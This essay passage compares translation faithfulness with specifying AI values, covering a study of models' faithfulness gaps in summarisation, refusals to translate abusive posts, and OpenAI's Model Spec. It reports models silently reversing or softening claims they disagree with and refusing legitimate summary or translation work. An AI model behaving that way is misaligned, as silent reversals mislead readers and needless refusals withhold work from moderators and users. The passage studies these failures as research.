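The researchers then asked 22 versions of various models to summarise each document. A language model sorted the summaries. It counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if the summary added a separate disclaimer. A summary that weakened, corrected or reversed the claim was unfaithful, and so was a refusal. The faithfulness gap is

gap = share of faithful summaries for agreeable claims − share of faithful summaries for disagreeable claims

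If a model summarises 99% of the agreeable documents faithfully and 70% of the disagreeable ones, the gap is 29 percentage points. Every model had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. Because the documents in each pair are so similar, the gap must come mainly from the claim.

Some developers publish versions of their models from different stages of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the gap grew. Developers usually train a model on example answers first, then do preference tuning. Here, the preference tuning used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

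| Model | Gap after training on examples | Gap after preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

The failures also became harder to notice. On health, science and social topics where safety training matters most, the larger Tulu model summarised 90.9% of the disagreeable documents faithfully before preference tuning and 36.3% after it. The share of summaries that reported the opposite of the document without warning rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share of hedged summaries, which might alert a reader to the change, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Other models failed more openly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused 46.6% of these requests and silently reversed only 1.3% of the claims.

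#### What caused the gap

Zahraei and colleagues propose that the models learned to do this from the preference data. If raters mark a faithful summary of a false health claim as the worse answer because they want harmless answers, the model learns to avoid such summaries.

To test this, the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summaries of disagreeable documents became the preferred answers, then reran only the DPO stage. The gap fell by about half, from 21.6 to 10.7 points, even though the algorithm was the same.

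Other results complicate the explanation. When the researchers repeated the whole process on a model of their own, training on examples produced a gap of 9.7 points and preference tuning with DPO added 12.1 points, only a little over half of the total. Removing the safety data from both stages reduced the final gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Without those data, the models became more faithful on safety topics but slightly less faithful on mathematics and general facts, perhaps because they relied more on their own knowledge.

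The researchers also scored the summaries with Tulu's reward model. The faithful summary scored higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics, such as political questions, and in 78.6% on safety topics. Faithful summaries scored higher least often on the topics where the models were least faithful. But the simplest version of the explanation would require unfaithful summaries to score higher overall, and they did not.

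Zahraei and colleagues do not blame DPO itself. Training with another algorithm on the same preferences might produce the same habit. To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data, researchers would have to train matching models on identical data with several algorithms, which nobody has done for this question. The safer conclusion is that tuning as a whole creates the gap, which grows most during preference tuning.

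Instructing models to be faithful is unreliable, since it helped most models but made five of fifteen worse. The instruction also told models not to add opinions, so Gemma 3 12B stopped writing the disclaimers that had let it report a claim while openly disagreeing with it. On social topics, its share of faithful summaries fell by 26.3 percentage points.

The artificial documents probably exaggerate how serious the problem is in ordinary use. The researchers also had models summarize 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When simply asked for a summary, models were unfaithful in 37% to 46% of cases, but mostly by softening the claims. Across all prompts and models in this test, only two of 4,592 responses silently reversed a claim.

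#### Would translations change in the same way?

Zahraei and colleagues did not test translation and list it among the open questions. Their results give some reason to expect a smaller effect in translation. Most of the openly available models had their smallest gaps when asked to copy a document's conclusion almost word for word. A translation also follows its source closely, and Asscher and colleagues found that models mostly favour faithful representation when they translate. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 had its largest gap, 45.4 points, on the copying task, so a closely defined task doesn't guarantee a small gap.

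Researchers could test this by having models from each stage of training translate the paired documents into French. Bilingual judges would check whether the French makes the same claim with the same force. The earlier study, which found that ChatGPT-4 toned down political texts, cannot replace this test because it compared finished models and didn't follow one model through training.

Anyone running the test would also have to decide what counts as faithful. Zahraei and colleagues accept a separate disclaimer, which resembles a translator's note and fits Nord's duty to tell readers about changes. A patient organisation might instead want a dangerous claim corrected in the text of a translated leaflet, though most people would still object if nobody told them about the correction.

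### Refusing to translate insults

Safety training can make a model refuse to translate some texts. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) looked for abusive posts in 17 languages by translating them into English and running an English detector. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a safety-tuned model, refused to translate some of the posts. Refusals were most common for Thai and rare for many other languages.

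These refusals are a problem because a moderator has to understand a post to decide whether to remove it, and the model is most likely to refuse to translate the worst posts. The moderator can at least see a refusal, and can then try another system or ask a person.

Bell and colleagues then trained the original model further on translation, and refusals fell in every language. The program they used to spot refusals made mistakes. When people checked a sample of the outputs it had flagged, all the Thai and German ones were real refusals, but only 40% of the Arabic ones were. The retrained model translated every post in that sample. In some languages with little training text, though, the detector became less accurate when it used the retrained model's translations.

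Softened wording would be harder to spot. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase thousands of English sentences, many containing slurs or obscenities, without telling it to make them more polite. It openly refused only 232 times in 70,041 attempts. Linguists who didn't know which sentences were the originals rated a sample on four levels, from polite to taboo. Sentences that began as taboo became more polite by 1.7 levels on average, and derogatory ones by 0.9.

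Part of that drop would occur anyway, because when ratings vary, a sentence already at the top of the scale can only move down. A paraphraser may also have more freedom than a translator to choose a politer word. Still, a system that made the same changes while translating an abusive message for a court would remove evidence of the abuse.

### From translation to advice

Suppose a developer is training a chatbot to advise people on whether to move a frail parent into a care home against the parent's wishes. Two well-informed raters may prefer different answers because one prioritizes safety and the other independence.

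Some lessons from translation apply directly to reward models. If the developer pools the raters' choices, a reward model trained on them can't separate one rater's preferences from another's. The reward may also mix a disputed preference with clear writing and correct facts, as translation metrics do even though they have a source text to check against. We can infer this possibility without the two tasks being alike, but we have to measure how often it happens in the new task, since we can't estimate the size of a reward model's bias towards safety from a metric's bias towards literal idioms.

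METR's way of checking a score should carry over as well. METR showed the output to people who would have to live with it and whose opinions had not gone into the score. The chatbot's developer could ask families, including the parents, to judge answers that the reward model rates highly. Their disagreements might show what the score had left out, though they would not reveal the right answer.

Improvements in translation don't support a similar forecast. A gain of 14 points on idioms doesn't mean that the same training would improve advice by 14 points, because the reward, the judges and the test would all be different. If the advice improved in several languages, that wouldn't show that speakers of those languages agree about what children owe their parents. Christiano gave a similar warning about his proposed honesty test.

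Checks that compare the output with a source also stop working, because the chatbot's advice has no source. If the family asks the chatbot to summarise a care home's inspection report, the checks work again for that summary. It should give the inspectors' findings accurately whether or not the chatbot would recommend the home, and paired reports could test this.

The rebuilt preference pairs worked in the same limited way. Zahraei and colleagues had already decided that a summary should report its source, and they could tell which of two summaries did so, so they changed the labels to match. A developer can use this method to remove a flaw from the chatbot's advice, such as an invented rule about who pays for care. But for the question of safety or independence, the developer would first have to decide which answer to label as better, and the raters disagree about that.

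## What the translation dispute suggests for specifying an AI's values

If raters can't agree on whether a care-home chatbot should put safety or independence first, its developer can at least write down how the chatbot should handle requests where the two conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents of this kind. Like a translator's brief, they state what the work is for and leave most of the details to whoever does it.

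OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The Spec's guidance now follows five values, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026): faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, says that the Spec describes intended behaviour. OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

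### A brief and a specification side by side

| | Translator's brief | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The client, sometimes with the translator's help | OpenAI, though developers and users add instructions within its limits |
| What it covers | One job | Everything people ask the models to do |
| Whom it affects | Readers, the author and the people in the text | Users, and other people whom the models' actions affect |
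| What it leaves to judgment | Most of the wording | Style, and situations that no instruction addresses |
| Who can change it | The client | OpenAI, though developers and users can override some defaults |

A client who orders a patient leaflet knows who will read it, but OpenAI has to write for people whose purposes conflict, so the Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that only the Spec can give instructions at the highest level, called root. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context alone can displace the weakest defaults. Within these limits, the chatbot's developer could still write a brief, such as "put the parent's independence first unless there is immediate danger". The Spec therefore works more like the standing terms on which a translation agency accepts briefs than like a single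 brief.

Standing terms also contain value choices. In October OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance so that style could follow people's preferences. Mowshowitz objects that the cuts affected instructions to be curious and to love humanity, and that loving humanity is not a style. Translators have similar disputes over "tu" and "vous", a choice that seems stylistic but can make a friend sound like a stranger.

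Neither document gives much power to the people it affects. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that the useful question is whether an AI system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it. Asking whether the system is aligned with human values in the abstract makes little sense, on this view. LaCroix distinguishes "shareholders", who build, sell, regulate or use a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects, and expects the most serious failures where these are different people.

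Suppose a woman asks the chatbot whether to move her frail father into a care home. The answer may suit her and the company that runs the chatbot but harm her father, who has never used the chatbot. Under the Spec's value of care, a model should consider the circumstances of people like him. But he has no place in the chain of command, because he can't give the model instructions.

### What researchers take values to be

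A good translation brief at least identifies its readers, but research on aligning AI with human values often doesn't specify whose values it means. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject and found that 91% did not name a specific group whose values a model should follow. Although 79% neither defined nor described values, 90% treated them as measurable. Most (82%) used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% started from principles.

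The sample partly explains why preferences dominate. Smart and colleagues looked only at papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential works, and at least three of those works are about training models on human feedback. Some of the percentages are uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed about what a paper said. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of about 85%, but the fifteen questions in their table average 70%. The reviewers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, and only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. They agreed more often (85.5%) on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, and the gap between 82% and 9% is too large for their disagreements to explain.

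"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" says that it aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than with human values more broadly. Anyone who knows this can ask whether those people's preferences suit a hospital in another country, just as a publisher can ask whether a translation for American readers will suit readers in India.

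### When instructions run out or conflict

No brief covers every situation. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz quotes passages from the Spec that warn against two errors. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in situations nobody foresaw, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment".

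Suppose the daughter asks for help with an angry email to her father. The model can point out that she may regret sending it, but should not treat its guess about her later feelings as "a decision the user has already made". If a request is unclear, the model should cover the likely meanings or ask what the user means. OpenAI wants its models to read developers' instructions and the Spec the same way.

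The chain of command settles many conflicts between instructions because the higher-ranking instruction wins. It helps less when the five values conflict, which Mowshowitz says they often do. He complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance for hard cases. A client makes the same mistake by asking for a translation that is complete, natural and short without saying which quality to sacrifice first.

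Researchers have looked for such gaps systematically. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests in which principles from model specifications conflict. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI prioritized these principles differently, and the researchers found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications. *SpecEval* (2025) also found signs of faults in the wording of specifications. Both studies predate October 2026, so they can't show whether the new Spec is clearer.

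Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's Spec consists of principles and rules of action, and that the October revision may have widened the difference. Roughly, OpenAI is writing a more detailed brief, while Anthropic is trying to train a better translator. Good character offers some guidance when no rule applies, but it may not settle whether kindness to the daughter matters more than respect for her father, just as two translators who had sworn Chesterman's professional oath could choose different words. A specific rule makes it easier to check whether the model complied, though somebody still has to choose the rule.

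There is a good case for relying on judgment. Professional translators often work without a full brief and infer the purpose from the text and the situation. Models can do this too, as Gemma 4 did when it wrote its own brief. OpenAI's revised Spec has a new subsection on using conversations and memories to understand what people want. If the daughter has already mentioned her father's three falls, she doesn't need to explain to the chatbot why she is asking about care homes. Most requests are easier than hers, and a model can help someone plan a train journey without a settled theory of human values.

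But a model that infers what users want can end up flattering them. Under the Spec, users may ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it. The model can also learn more from context about the daughter's wishes than about her father's, and even if it knew both, it would still have to judge how much weight each deserves.

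### Fix the purpose and measure against it

The purpose-relative view of translation suggests that developers should state a system's purpose and test whether the system achieves it. This has worked very well for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists can compare its predictions with shapes they have measured. LaCroix attributes part of AlphaFold's success to a narrow target that is easy to formalise and directly concerns few people.

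OpenAI tries to measure whether its models follow the Spec, which is a much broader question. Its alignment blog describes an automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, that receives the Spec and scores a model's response. To check the grader's marking guides, people label invented responses as compliant or non-compliant. When a guide and a label conflict, reviewers look for an error in the guide, in the grader's reading of it or in the human label.

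This is a sensible way to catch careless mistakes. But two people can read the Spec carefully and still disagree about whether the chatbot should have encouraged the move. Perhaps none of the three is wrong, because the Spec may allow both answers. Changing a label would make the measurements more consistent by adding a value judgment that the Spec doesn't contain.

LaCroix's example of predictive policing is harder still. The stated purpose is to reduce crime, but the programs learn from arrest records, which partly reflect where police have been looking. Heavily policed areas produce more arrests, so the programs send more police there. Better crime data might correct this mistake, but it would not settle how many innocent people the police may stop for each burglary they prevent. Residents who are often stopped may answer that question differently from people who mainly fear burglars.

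LaCroix goes further and argues that for sufficiently complex goals, nobody can measure how misaligned a system is, even in principle, because we could use any reliable measure of the gap between a goal and its stand-in to build a better stand-in. This seems too strong, since METR's maintainers had no formula for good code but still found faults in code that had passed its tests. Their reviews were probably too slow and expensive to use as a training score, but they did reveal a gap. LaCroix's claim that measuring misalignment requires some view of the true goal is more plausible. The maintainers shared such a view, at least roughly, but the care-home raters may not.

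Buyers may also skip the measuring. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed its training method, Constitutional AI, made them value-aligned, although nobody had evaluated the method independently.

### Hold some requirements whatever the purpose

Equivalence theorists are most convincing when a translation drops a "not" or reverses a claim. A specification can likewise include requirements that apply to every ordinary job, whether the user wants a poem or a tax return. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) called human safety and human rights "paramount" and set out "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz says the October revision left unchanged. KIberblick describes a new section on human oversight, under which a model should make its errors and risks visible and not evade monitoring, correction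 or shutdown.

Many people who disagree about values could accept such a list. One paper that Smart and colleagues quote assumes that researchers don't need to solve the hard philosophical questions to align a model well enough to avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes". Similarly, translators don't need a theory of meaning to know that 50 mg is the wrong dose.

LaCroix is more pessimistic about shared values. LaCroix argues that if "human values" means what everyone prefers, there are almost none, because people's preferences conflict, while words that everyone accepts, such as "justice" and "welfare", are too vague to guide a system. But people with different preferences can still reject the same things. For example, a rater who puts safety first and one who puts independence first would both reject a chatbot that invents a rule about who pays for care. LaCroix's argument therefore works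 better against a complete set of shared values than against a short list of shared prohibitions.

Even a short list can go wrong, because strict requirements need exceptions that their writers may not foresee. Mowshowitz says the revised Spec puts more emphasis at root level on violations of applicable laws. Laws differ, even though obeying them sounds like a requirement that nearly everyone shares. If a dissident asks a model to translate a leaflet that her government has banned, a strict rule against helping anyone break local law would require the model to refuse. Many people would think that refusal was wrong, even if her government approved of it.

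Positive duties create another difficulty because they can conflict. A model can usually obey any number of prohibitions by doing nothing, but it can't always both protect the father from another fall and respect his wish to stay at home. Doing nothing can also cause harm, as when a model refuses to translate abuse that a moderator needs to understand.

### Owe loyalty to several parties

Nord's principle of loyalty doesn't determine who should prevail when the author, the client and the readers disagree, but a fair procedure might. LaCroix discusses Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's proposal that people who disagree about values may still agree on how to make a decision. If the procedure is inclusive, transparent and fair, an AI system may count as aligned even though some people dislike the result.

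The dispute over "Son of God" shows how this can help. An outside panel heard the case and explained its recommendations, and Wycliffe pledged to follow them. None of this required all Christians to agree about which misunderstanding was worse. LaCroix also describes attempts to build similar methods into AI. Jury learning keeps different evaluators' judgments separate instead of averaging them, and the Habermas Machine is designed to approximate a structured democratic debate.

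The Model Spec's chain of command is also a procedure, but it ranks people by their authority over the system, not by how much a decision affects them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants "AI that more people can access, understand, and help shape" and promises to keep improving the Spec as it learns from research, use and feedback. Outsiders can therefore influence the document, but OpenAI decides what goes in it. One can defend this arrangement, since somebody has to answer for the result, and a public vote could remove protections that a minority needs. Still, OpenAI's role is closer to that of a client who consults readers before writing the brief than to that of an independent panel.

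Fair procedures are hardest to design for people who can't take part. If the father has dementia, somebody has to speak for him, and the daughter who may know him best may also be the person whose life would be easier if he moved. Taking part isn't always enough. More than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, but many did not agree to what Britain later claimed. LaCroix warns that differences in power, expertise and information give some people more influence over any real procedure. Even an ideal procedure would not make a system easier to inspect or guarantee that its training score matched what people had decided.

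People also have to agree on how to weight their preferences. When advisers and tenants wanted different versions of a housing guide, the office's weighting could have changed which version was chosen, even if everyone's preferences stayed the same. If each group prefers the rule that favours it, the choice of rule becomes another contested value judgment. People may find it easier to agree on a rule before they know which cases it will decide.

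### Values have no agreed source text

The comparison with translation is limited because human values have no agreed original for an AI system to be faithful to. A translator can put the English leaflet next to the French one and look for the missing "not", but nobody can check an AI's values this way.

People have proposed several substitutes for a source text. Instructions come closest, but they are incomplete. Choices reveal something about what people value, but they include mistakes and leave out the reasons. What people would want after careful thought may be a better guide, and the Spec asks models to consider it. But in most cases people haven't done that thinking yet, so the source text doesn't exist and the model has to predict what it would contain.

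Some philosophers and religious believers hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's wishes. If they are right, a model's values could match those facts or fail to, but people still have no account of the facts that they all accept. This would be like Christiano's Klingon example, where a translation can be right or wrong even though nobody can check it.

A bad translation also leaves Paul's letter to the Romans unchanged, while people's values can change as they take advice from an AI system. LaCroix notes that developers may then retrain a model on data that its earlier use has influenced. If a chatbot has encouraged thousands of families to put safety first, their later choices may seem to confirm that it understood them correctly.

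This difference matters least for the proposal to measure against a purpose. A medicine leaflet written from scratch has no source text either, but researchers can still count how many patients take the right dose. Loyalty also largely still applies, because a chatbot's developer can owe honesty to users and to the people those users talk about, even though there is no author. The difference matters most for checks for omissions and reversals, which need a source text to compare with the output.

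These checks still work wherever a conversation supplies its own source. If the daughter writes "Don't email my father" and the model emails him, it has reversed her instruction as plainly as a translation that drops the "not". The Spec can also serve as a source, which is how OpenAI's grader uses it. But a close match between a model's behaviour and the Spec doesn't show that the Spec is right. A careful translation of a patient's leaflet can also match its source and repeat a misprinted dose.
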